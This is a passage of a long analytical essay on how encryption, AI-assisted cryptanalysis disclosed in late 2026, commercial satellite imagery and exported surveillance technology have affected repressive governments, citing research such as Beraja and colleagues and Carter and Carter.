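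The technology's apparent victory lasted only a few years. Under a 2019 law, Russian internet providers had to install equipment that lets the regulator inspect and slow particular kinds of traffic, so it no longer needed to block whole ranges of addresses. The regulator blocked Signal in 2024. In 2025 it restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and the government required new phones to come with Max, a domestic messenger that is not end-to-end encrypted by default. By February 2026 the Kremlin had confirmed blocking WhatsApp and was recommending Max instead. Russia may have taken so much longer than China because it is harder to force people off an app that their relatives, employers and even soldiers use than to keep it out in the first place.

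### Democracies ask for a way in

Democratic governments have also tried to get at encrypted data. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted online backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. American officials objected because the order covered people outside Britain, and in August they said Britain had backed down. In October the press reported a new order limited to British users.

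In the European Union the dispute concerns images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities should be able to order messaging services to detect such images. End-to-end encrypted apps would have had to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exempt encrypted messages. The member governments argued until November 2025, when they settled on a position without compulsory scanning.

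Police and child protection groups have a serious case for access to encrypted messaging apps. Abusers do use them, and if a judge can authorise a search of a house, it is not obvious why a phone should be different. Cryptographers reply that searching one house doesn't make other houses less secure, but building police access into an app weakens it for everyone, because every user runs the same software. In 2024 American officials found that hackers working for China had broken into US phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American agencies then advised people to use end-to-end encrypted apps.

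The cryptographers' argument is stronger when applied to autocracies. If Apple can honestly tell Beijing that it is unable to read some data, Beijing has to threaten a ban to get access. Once Apple has built a way in for London, it can only tell Beijing that it is unwilling to use it. The European Court of Human Rights reached a related conclusion in February 2024, when it held in a Russian Telegram user's case over the FSB's order that forcing a company to weaken encryption for all its users was disproportionate. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction and ignored the judgment.

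### The discoveries of late 2026

All these disputes rest on the assumption that the mathematical problems behind the encryption are too hard to solve. Researchers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve the ones behind both RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange. No such machine exists yet, and in 2024 the United States published replacement standards, most of them based on different mathematics involving structures called lattices.

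On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased version of its Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper described a quantum attack on the new standards and the other three supported the security of lattice systems. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, so it does not threaten anyone's messages.

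A more serious warning followed two days later. The NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Google,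 backed the agencies' advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

The agencies have not named the affected systems, so outsiders have tried to infer them from the advice. The NSA told operators to look for uses of elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, but still accepts RSA as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also thinks the attack must run on ordinary computers, since a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers. Steven Bellovin, a Columbia University computer scientist, concludes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that some curves are no longer strong enough, and that AI has probably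 made no progress against RSA.

Others are more cautious. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Adam Back pointed out that the NSA's approved list has left out P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, since 2015. The article also reports that Schneier had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, which to a cryptographer means only that it is weaker than its designers intended. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London lists a better attack using ordinary computers, a better quantum algorithm and better quantum error correction as possible explanations, and says that no public evidence favours any of them.

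Back's point weakens the inference from the NSA's list, but it doesn't explain why Google acted. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256 (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Google may be following the NSA, but Valsorda's reading still seems the most likely. If it is right, many private messages are affected, because Signal and WhatsApp long used 256-bit curves by default (Wang, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, 2026).

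### A check that can expire

A new algorithm protects only the messages that people send after they install it. An adversary who recorded earlier encrypted messages can keep them until an attack becomes practical, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. The NSA has secrets that it wants to keep for 75 years, but Bellovin thinks most people needn't worry, since few of them care whether someone reads their shopping history that far in the future.

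Dissidents need their messages to stay secret for a long time, so their position is closer to the NSA's than to the shopper's. Lukashenko had been president for 26 years when the 2020 protests began, so a Belarusian who criticised him privately in his first term could still have gone to prison for it in his fifth. Storing the messages would also be cheap. If ten million people each sent 50 one-kilobyte texts a day, a year's worth would take up about 180 terabytes, which fits on ten large hard drives. An autocrat who controls the internet providers can collect much of this unnoticed.

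Reading a conversation could take much more computing, because modern messengers keep agreeing new keys as it goes on and an attacker would have to break many of them. If breaking each key takes weeks on a supercomputer, only a few targets will be worth the effort. Signal (since 2023) and Apple's iMessage (since 2024) also combine the elliptic-curve exchange with a lattice-based one, and an attacker would have to break both. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will get the improvement without any action by their owners. People whose governments block the apps or the app stores need it most, but will probably get it later.

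Whitehouse expects exploitation of the new discovery to remain "the domain of national security", which would let the United States, and perhaps China or Russia, use it well before Belarus or Iran could. That advantage may not last. Academics independently discovered GCHQ's secret method within a few years, and if Zvi's account is right, at least two companies have already made findings of this kind.

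## Has commercial satellite imagery restrained repressive governments?

Satellite photographs can show outsiders something a state is hiding, such as a prison camp in a district closed to journalists. Nobody has to get a visa or smuggle film over the border to take them. A government can jam a foreign radio station, but it has no practical way to stop a satellite from passing several hundred kilometres overhead.

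Rulers can buy the same images. But a ruler can already send someone to look at a district he controls, so he gains more from images of places he doesn't control, such as rebel territory or a neighbouring country. One would therefore expect commercial imagery to help rulers mostly in war, and their critics mostly in exposing what happens at home.

### What a satellite can see

What an analyst can see depends first on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table shows roughly how many pixels a 10-by-10-metre house and an ordinary car would fill.

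| Width of one pixel | Example | Pixels on the house | Pixels on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | Landsat 1 (1972) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 30 m | Landsat 7 (1999) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 m | SPOT 1 (1986) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 m | Planet's small satellites (2017) | 11 | 1 |
| 1 m | IKONOS (1999) | 100 | 8 |
| 30 cm | WorldView-3 (2014) | 1,100 | 90 |

Detecting a change can take far fewer pixels than recognising an object. When a village of several hundred huts burns, the ash changes the colour of a group of neighbouring pixels, even if the individual huts were too small to see. A study for the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) used this to work out from old Landsat images with 30-metre pixels when villages in Darfur, in western Sudan, had burned between 2002 and 2008. It could date some fires to within two weeks, where earlier records gave only the approximate year.

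At one-metre resolution, an analyst can count huts. At 30 centimetres, according to the satellite camera maker L3Harris (2023), an analyst can tell types of vehicle apart and see a large crowd, but not usually a single person. A body lying in a road is five or six pixels long and looks like a dark smudge, so an analyst needs a video or a witness to confirm what it is. Freshly dug earth is easier to spot because its colour and texture differ from those of the ground around it.

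The other limit is revisit time, the time between chances to photograph the same place. Landsat 1 passed over the same place every 18 days. If soldiers dug a grave and filled it in between two passes, the satellite recorded at most a patch of turned soil, and cloud could hide even that. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and at night, but those images are harder to interpret.

### From state secret to shop window

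The United States began taking spy photographs from orbit in 1960, using satellites that dropped their film back to Earth in capsules. From 1976 it had satellites that sent pictures down in real time, according to The Space Review's *Intersections in real time*. The Soviet Union had its own spy satellites, and both countries kept their pictures secret.

Landsat, an American civilian programme for mapping crops and minerals, sold its images to anyone from 1972, but they were too coarse to be a military concern. France's SPOT 1, launched in February 1986, could pick out large buildings. Two months later a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded. While Soviet officials said as little as possible, newspapers and television stations abroad showed SPOT and Landsat images of the plant.

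American companies wanted to compete with the French. A 1992 law let them apply for licences, and in 1994 the Clinton administration agreed to license cameras nearly as sharp as those of some spy satellites. IKONOS, the first commercial satellite with one-metre resolution, was launched in September 1999. Google Earth brought free high-resolution pictures to home computers in 2005, although many were months or years old. By late 2017 Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, was photographing almost all of the world's land every day with satellites about the size of a shoebox.

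The American licences include a condition called shutter control, which lets the government order a company, on national security or foreign policy grounds, not to collect or release images of a given area. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that such an order largely avoids the constitutional ban on censoring the press in advance because it goes to a satellite operator, not a newspaper.

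The US government has never formally used this power, because it has had easier ways to get the same result. In October 2001, as it began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to IKONOS's images of the country, for more than $1.9 million according to KeepTrack (2026). The government has also asked companies to hold images back. In 1996 Congress barred American firms from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign sellers.

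### What the pictures exposed

In the months before Bahrain's 2006 parliamentary election, Bahrainis used Google Earth to compare the ruling Al Khalifa family's palaces and private islands with the crowded villages where many of the country's Shia majority lived. The government briefly blocked the program, which made people more curious, and an anonymous file of annotated images circulated by email. The main Shia opposition group then won 17 of the 40 elected seats, but it had boycotted the previous election, so nobody can say how many of those seats it owed to the images. In 2011 the government crushed mass protests with the help of Saudi troops, and the Al Khalifa still rule.

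North Korea's government denies that it has political prison camps. *The Hidden Gulag*, a 2003 report by David Hawk for an American human rights committee, printed satellite photographs in which former prisoners had identified the barracks, mines and execution grounds. A United Nations commission estimated in 2014 that the camps still held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. One large camp seems to have closed in about 2012, but there is no evidence that publicity was the reason. Outsiders still don't know what happened to many of its prisoners.

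Publicity may have had more effect in Xinjiang, where the Chinese state also built dense surveillance systems. In 2018 Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, matched local governments' construction tenders with Google Earth images to find suspected internment camps for Uyghurs and other Muslims. That August, Chinese officials told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres. In October the regional government changed its rules to authorise "vocational" centres, and in December 2019 it announced that all the trainees had graduated.

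The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, reported in September 2020 that fences or walls had come down at about 70 of the more than 380 suspected detention sites it had found, mostly low-security ones. But 61 sites showed new building work in the year to July 2020, and about half of those were high-security. The exposure clearly changed what China said, and perhaps where it held people. It also raised the policy's economic cost by contributing to the 2021 US ban on most imports from Xinjiang, though leaked documents and former detainees contributed at least as much as the images.

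Commercial satellite images disproved Russia's account of the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv, within days. After Russian troops withdrew at the end of March 2022, reporters found bodies along Yablonska Street, and Russia's defence ministry said Ukrainians had staged the scene after the troops left. *The New York Times* compared images from the American company Maxar with a video filmed from a car, and found dark objects in the same positions as the bodies from 11 March, when Russia held the town. Russia kept denying the killings, and two weeks later Vladimir Putin gave an honorary title to the brigade that Ukraine blamed for them.

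### Did watching Darfur protect it?

These cases can't show what the governments would have done if nobody had been looking. Darfur comes closer to a test, because Amnesty International announced in advance which villages it would watch.

Sudan's army and its allied militias, the Janjaweed, had been burning villages in Darfur since 2003. In one of them, Donkey Dereis, 1,171 homes disappeared between 2004 and 2006, according to Government Technology. Amnesty's website Eyes on Darfur, launched in June 2007, showed 12 villages that were still standing and invited the public to monitor them through regularly updated images. The hope was that commanders would hold back if they knew that images of an attack would be online within days.

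Amnesty International USA's *Darfur* (2009) reported that attackers damaged four of the 12 villages between January 2008 and March 2009. This does not prove that the project failed, because Amnesty had picked villages that looked likely to be attacked. According to Amnesty International UK, they were near water, militias or recent fighting. If half of such villages would have been damaged anyway, we would expect six of the 12 to be damaged, so four would be weak evidence that the project helped. Even if it had no effect, four or fewer would be damaged about 19% of the time by chance.

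Gordon's working paper *Monitoring conflict to deter violence* compared villages that Amnesty monitored by satellite with unmonitored ones and reported more violence around the monitored villages. Attackers may have wanted to show contempt for foreign pressure, or to punish villagers who seemed to have foreign friends. Amnesty may also have picked villages where danger was already growing, which would have fared worse even without monitoring. Analysts who photograph a village every few days will also find damage that they would miss elsewhere. The study is decent evidence against a strong protective effect, but it doesn't establish that the monitoring did harm.

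Later monitoring in Sudan was not visibly more effective. The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney co-founded in 2010, tried to warn of attacks before they happened, whereas earlier projects had mostly documented them afterwards. Raymond and co-authors (2013) describe how its analysts at Harvard had unusually quick access to new images. In March 2011 the project published images of the violence in the disputed town of Abyei, but the Sudanese army seized the town in May. In *Sudan*, Heck, Davies and colleagues (2013) reviewed imagery from January 2011 to mid-2012, a period throughout which the project was publishing, and found that more than 2,000 homes and other structures had apparently been deliberately destroyed.

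It may also have put people at risk. In January 2012 it published images of a road under construction near rebel territory in South Kordofan, and within days rebels captured 29 Chinese road workers in the area. The report was free online, so the rebels could have read it, but nobody has shown that they did.

The strongest claim of success comes from Chad, where the government had demolished thousands of homes in the capital, N'Djamena. Amnesty published before-and-after satellite images in 2009, and an evaluation by Amnesty International (2021) of its own satellite work concluded that the project had helped to end the forced evictions. Amnesty has an interest in reporting success, but its conclusion is plausible because Chad's president depended on French military support and foreign donors, and could stop the demolitions without endangering his rule. Sudan's rulers had more reason to continue,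 because they saw the villages they burned as the rebels' base.

### Denial, bulldozers and burial

Governments that expect satellite surveillance can also destroy the evidence it would reveal. Myanmar's army drove some 700,000 Rohingya Muslims into Bangladesh in 2017, and Human Rights Watch used satellite images to identify more than 350 burned villages. It reported that by February 2018 bulldozers had flattened at least 55 of them, clearing the trees as well as the ruins. The government said it was preparing the land for returning refugees, but the clearing still deprived investigators of the sites.

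The massacre in El Fasher, North Darfur, was probably the most closely watched up to that time. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, had been fighting Sudan's military government since 2023 and besieged the city for about 18 months. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, directed by Nathaniel Raymond, who had led the Harvard team, had been trying to predict attacks using satellites and reports from the ground, according to The World's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* (2023). The lab warned repeatedly that the RSF would kill civilians if the city fell, and in August 2025 it mapped some 30 kilometres of earth walls penning civilians in.

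The RSF took El Fasher on 26 October 2025. Within two days the Yale lab had published images of clusters of objects the size of human bodies, with reddish stains on the ground beside some of them. By December it had counted about 150 such clusters, nearly 60 of which had vanished by late November. Patches of disturbed earth had appeared near where people had died. The lab concluded that the RSF was burning and burying the evidence. The images forced the RSF's leader to admit to "violations", and he promised an investigation. But the warnings had been public for more than a year, and no government had sent troops to protect the city.

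Exposure may still matter to courts. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court convicted a Janjaweed commander, Ali Kushayb, of crimes committed in Darfur in 2003 and 2004. But the court relied mainly on witnesses, and a commander deciding whether to burn a village may not worry much about a trial two decades later.

### Autocrats as customers

In 2023 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies, Spacety and Head Aerospace, for supplying images of Ukraine to Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* recounts that in 2025 the United States accused another Chinese company of supplying imagery that helped the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, target American warships. In May 2026 it sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing imagery to Iran. One of them had built and launched a satellite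 that Iran acquired in 2024, according to the *Financial Times*.

Western satellite companies may have unknowingly helped Russia plan missile strikes on Ukraine. *The Atlantic* reported in March 2024 that Ukrainian officers had noticed Western commercial satellites photographing particular sites shortly before Russian missiles hit them, and suspected that Russia was ordering the pictures through intermediaries. The pattern could also arise because journalists and missile planners are both interested in power stations and airfields. Ukraine was worried enough to sign an agreement with several satellite companies that May to limit sales of images of its territory.

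The trade in satellite images is getting more dangerous as delivery gets faster. An attacker can use a day-old image to hit a building, but needs a much more recent one to hit a parked aircraft or a moored ship. *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Vantor, as Maxar's imagery business is now called, delivered a 30-centimetre-resolution image of its own sales meeting in 13 minutes.

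### Who gets cut off

Elected governments have also cut off satellite imagery to people fighting or investigating autocrats. Seyler (2025) reported that Ukrainian forces lost access on 6 March 2025 to Maxar images supplied through an American government portal, because President Trump had suspended help to Ukraine. Access returned on 12 March, a day after US–Ukrainian talks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). Ukraine still had other suppliers, but the suspension came while its troops were under heavy attack in Russia's Kursk region.

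A longer blackout began a year later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. Planet's images helped reporters show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school in Minab that killed 175 people, and that Iran had done more damage to US bases than the Pentagon had admitted. Planet began delaying its pictures of the region on 6 March, first by four days and then by 14. On 4 April, at the US government's request, it started withholding them indefinitely.

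Officials feared that Iran would use the images to choose targets. That was reasonable in principle, but Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's pictures, and Iran had its own sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued that a two-week delay was enough to protect troops, and guessed that embarrassment explained any longer delay. Even a short delay does some harm to investigators' work, because governments' accounts are most in dispute in the first few days after a strike.

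During the blackout, while the United States was asking its own companies to withhold such pictures, Iranian state-affiliated media published 128 accurate satellite images of damaged bases. *The Washington Post* checked 109 of them against pictures from the European Union's Copernicus satellites. It documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment, according to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*.

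In July the EU agreed to an American request to delay Copernicus images of part of the Gulf by 24 hours (Al Arabiya, *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release*, 2026). By November an investigation had also found 24-hour delays over Gaza and the West Bank (Libnanews, *Images satellites*, 2026). Planet had restored some of its Middle East images by then. Kevin O'Connell, former head of the US government's Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other sellers had quickly offered images of the same places (Militarnyi, *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery*, 2026). If so, the restrictions mainly hurt customers who couldn't or wouldn't buy from China, including many newsrooms and aid agencies.

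Autocracies have been acquiring their own imaging satellites. A company in the United Arab Emirates has operated five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution since June 2026, and Pakistan added five satellites in the 16 months to April. Kelevitch points out that neither country is independent, since the Emirati satellites come from a partnership with a Finnish firm and China launched all of Pakistan's. But the Emirates can now choose what to photograph, and Washington can't switch the satellites off. The nearest equivalent for journalists and aid workers is Common Space, a nonprofit that wants to run a humanitarian satellite from outside American jurisdiction. In May 2026 it was still looking for a host country and funding to build the satellite.

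## What happened when governments could buy surveillance technology from abroad?

A ruler needs equipment on the ground to follow people around his own cities, because satellites can't do it. Most governments can't build this equipment themselves, and over the past twenty-five years they have increasingly bought it abroad, often with staff training and a low-interest loan included.

### What is for sale, and who sells it

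Interception equipment plugs into a phone company's network and copies chosen subscribers' calls, texts and locations to a police monitoring centre. Most democracies also require phone companies to install such equipment for police to use with a warrant. Filtering equipment inspects internet traffic and blocks banned sites and VPNs. City camera networks, which the Chinese company Huawei sells under the name Safe City, send video to a command centre where software can pick out faces and number plates. Greitens (2020) counts only platforms that combine data from several sources and analyse it for the police, so a city that has only bought some Chinese cameras is not included. Spyware takes over one phone at a time and reads what is on it.

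Companies in democracies sell all of these. Pakistan's authorities obtained theirs from companies in at least six countries, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025) names the German firm Utimaco and the Emirati firm Datafusion as the main suppliers of the phone interception system. The national firewall combined Chinese technology from Geedge Networks, American hardware from Niagara Networks, French software from Thales and servers once sold by the Canadian company Sandvine. Thales said it had nothing to do with the product's surveillance function, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

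The Diplomat's *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Pakistan* (2025) cites Amnesty's figure of more than four million people under surveillance. This figure is closer to the system's capacity than to the number of people whose calls someone is listening to. In 2024, a Pakistani court heard that phone companies had to give the agencies access to up to 2% of their subscribers at a time, or about four million people.

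Chinese companies compete largely on price. According to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Huawei's telecoms equipment costs up to 30% less than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies and cheap loans from a Chinese state bank.

### Did facial recognition prevent protests in China?

The best evidence on whether this equipment works comes from China, where local police buy it from domestic companies. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues compared 28,023 contracts between Chinese security agencies and facial-recognition companies with 9,267 incidents of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. They tracked each prefecture, a local government area that usually covers a city and its surroundings, quarter by quarter.

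Police bought more surveillance technology after unrest. An extra 18 incidents in a quarter (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.7 more contracts in the following quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. A booming prefecture might have had both more unrest and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather as an instrumental variable. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements for the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted it poorly, so the method relies on the combination of weather and unrest elsewhere in China that day.

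This raised the estimate to about 1.3 contracts. But the algorithm divides the data at random, and the estimate depends on the division. Across 100 divisions, the median estimate was about 0.8 contracts, not far above the result of the plain comparison. The finding that police bought more after unrest looks solid, but the estimate of 1.3 doesn't.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police bought most where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether unrest increased less during weather that usually brings people out if the police already owned more facial recognition. In prefectures with one standard deviation more of it, the increase was about a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no difference, presumably because officers could not watch all the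 footage.

Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how modern or well run a place is. But the one-quarter estimate is imprecise, and in some versions it meets only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather was random, police purchases were not, and a force that invests in facial recognition may also recruit more informers, which would reduce unrest too. The unrest data come from news reports, which may miss more protests where the police are better at keeping journalists away. Beraja and colleagues do not credit AI with most of China's political stability.

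The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. This was probably partly because the contracts gave firms police data, such as street video, to train their systems on. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so Chinese police spending was helping to develop products that foreign governments could then buy.

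### Xinjiang

China's most intensive surveillance is in Xinjiang. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes a system that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores for the Uyghur population. The police database at its centre, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, collects records from checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers used with the database and found that it treated using too much electricity or avoiding neighbours as suspicious.

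According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps, which the bulletin calls "education and training", and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. The government seems to have worried little about false alarms.

Software did not replace police officers in Xinjiang. In the year to mid-2017 the authorities advertised about 90,000 security jobs, and they later sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of local families. *AI-tocracy*, by contrast, finds that police who bought facial recognition hired fewer officers. The results may differ partly because the study's main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's provincial government signed almost 40% of the region's police AI contracts. A government that wants to check on millions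 of people may need more officers as its software flags more of them.

### Who bought surveillance AI, and when?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues built a database of international deals in surveillance technology. They began with 1,300 news stories, company announcements and other sources collected by the Carnegie Endowment, and confirmed that 313 of them described real deals. They then searched for more deals by the companies involved and by another 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold to 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of these deals and American companies made 215.

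Most of the analysis covers the 100 largest economies. It splits them by Polity score, which rates political institutions from −10 to 10, and treats countries below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. This group therefore includes countries where voters can still remove the government.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
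| All surveillance AI | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought about twice as much surveillance AI as the other group. They are also richer and buy more of most things, so Beraja and colleagues asked whether countries bought more surveillance AI than expected from their other high-tech imports. They used United Nations trade data on 16 product categories linked to technologies such as robots, drones and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one sold the other any products in each category.

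After adjusting for wealth and distance, an autocracy or weak democracy was 0.5 percentage points less likely than a strong democracy to buy surveillance AI from a given country, but 3.8 points less likely to buy another frontier product. The paper's claim that such governments are "more likely" to import surveillance AI is therefore true only relative to their other purchases, since they were about as likely to buy it as strong democracies of similar wealth.

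The differences between sellers are larger. A typical exporter was 36 percentage points less likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than another frontier product, while China was about 12 points more likely. China's surveillance sales also favoured autocracies and weak democracies by 22 points relative to its other frontier exports. American surveillance sales showed almost no tilt of this kind. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) announced bans on some surveillance sales, but the bans began only in 2018, and American sales favoured strong democracies even more before then.

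These comparisons use customs records, which cover most shipments of machinery, and a database that includes a surveillance deal only if someone publicised it. If Chinese firms publicise their sales more readily than others, the gap will look larger than it is. Beraja and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that Chinese and American companies both announced sales to Gulf monarchies, and that leaving out American exports hardly changes the results.

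The announcements also contain little information about how governments used what they bought. The database counts a German company's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and an Israeli tool that helped Brazilian police seize drug smugglers' assets. It gives prices for only about 5% of the deals. It probably misses many of the most sensitive ones, since interception and spyware companies rarely issue press releases. Carter and Carter cite a count of 700 cities with Huawei Safe City systems by 2019, so either the database misses many deals or some of those systems were very modest.

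In a year when an autocracy or weak democracy had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, it was 7.3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. That estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but after adjusting for each country's own trend it rises to 9.4 points and is significant. Purchases had not been rising in the years before the unrest. Strong democracies did not buy more when unrest rose, and autocracies and weak democracies did not respond to unrest by buying more of China's other frontier products or more American surveillance AI. A general expansion of Chinese trade would not produce this pattern.

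Yearly data can't show whether a deal came before or after protests in the same year, and a public tender can take many months. The measure of unrest is also very broad, covering more than 18 million events from news reports, including threats and expressions of disapproval as well as riots. Still, a government that buys cameras from China in the year its citizens protest probably has the protesters in mind.

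### Did the purchases make governments more repressive?

Beraja and colleagues also compared election quality before 2008 and in the late 2010s in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Elections deteriorated more in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. The researchers do not claim that the technology caused this, since a government that is becoming more repressive is likely to buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Two other results support this explanation. Buying American surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a similar, though less certain, decline in election quality. Governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

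Of the 21 countries that bought the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. A gap at least this wide in the same direction would occur about 11% of the time even if both groups had the same chance of becoming consolidated democracies.

Carter and Carter tested the effect on repression more directly, using records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. For each country that received a project, they estimated how its government would have behaved without one. They based this estimate on countries that received no project, adjusted to match the recipient's record in the years before the project. They measured behaviour using ratings by V-Dem's experts.

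After a Huawei project, autocracies filtered the internet more, shut it down more often, watched social media more closely and arrested more people for what they posted. The first three rose by about 20% to 25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and arrests rose by about 10% of it. Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. Chinese aid and weapons did not lead to similar increases, so the experts who rated the countries were probably not just giving worse marks to any country with a visible Chinese presence. The general spread of internet and phone connections did not lead to similar increases either.

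The projects were probably too small to have a large direct effect. The median project was worth $1.2 million, and most of the money went on communications. One project of about this size gave Kampala, Uganda's capital, 20 cameras at ten sites. A purchase like that seems unlikely to make a president more willing to shut down the internet, since a shutdown takes little equipment. Some rulers may have bought from Huawei because they had already decided to tighten control. Matching countries on their past behaviour cannot rule this out if the decision and the purchase came in the same year.

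Other researchers have found less evidence of an effect. Gagliardone (2020) examined Chinese support for African communications and concluded that greater support had not led to more authoritarianism in the recipient countries. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* finds little direct evidence that Chinese products have more authoritarian potential than those from elsewhere. These results need not contradict Carter and Carter, who found an effect only in autocracies, because averaging across autocracies and democracies could hide it.

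Steven Feldstein, the political scientist who wrote the Carnegie report, argued in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace that domestic politics matters more than Chinese supply. In countries such as China and Russia, digital tools can transform an already capable security service. He thinks they achieve less in countries such as Uganda because few officers can analyse the information and act on it.

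A supplier can make up for some of that weakness by lending its own staff. In 2018 Ugandan security officers put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they could not use it properly until Huawei engineers who shared their office helped them. Huawei denied this. Museveni won the 2021 and 2026 elections and cut off the internet during both.

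Huawei also reportedly helped Zambian security forces track down and arrest critical journalists under President Edward Lungu. Lungu lost the 2021 election and left office. Kasenally (2022) warned in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius* that a Safe City and other digital projects could speed up the erosion of democracy there. Two years later, someone leaked recordings of tapped phone calls, and the government banned social media days before an election. It lifted the ban within about a day, then lost all its directly elected seats. Both governments abused surveillance, but voters could still remove them. More generally, Carter and Carter found that democracies with strong courts, free media and active civic groups were less likely to use Huawei technology for repression.

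### What the Geedge leak revealed

Governments that bought an internet filter used to have to run it with their own staff. Geedge Networks, founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of China's Great Firewall, offers something closer to a subscription. In September 2025, hacktivists published 572 gibibytes of documents and code from the company and a related research laboratory. According to *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026), the files show deployments in Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia, as well as in China.

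Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge's employees in China manage foreign clients' systems remotely, and that the laboratory's students have received data on the clients' internet users. Geedge also runs test projects in Xinjiang and other Chinese regions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* adds that clients can receive features first tested in China through software updates. Remote management and updates weaken Feldstein's argument about countries with poorly trained security services, since buyers need fewer experts of their own. They also leave buyers dependent on a foreign company that can see their citizens' traffic.

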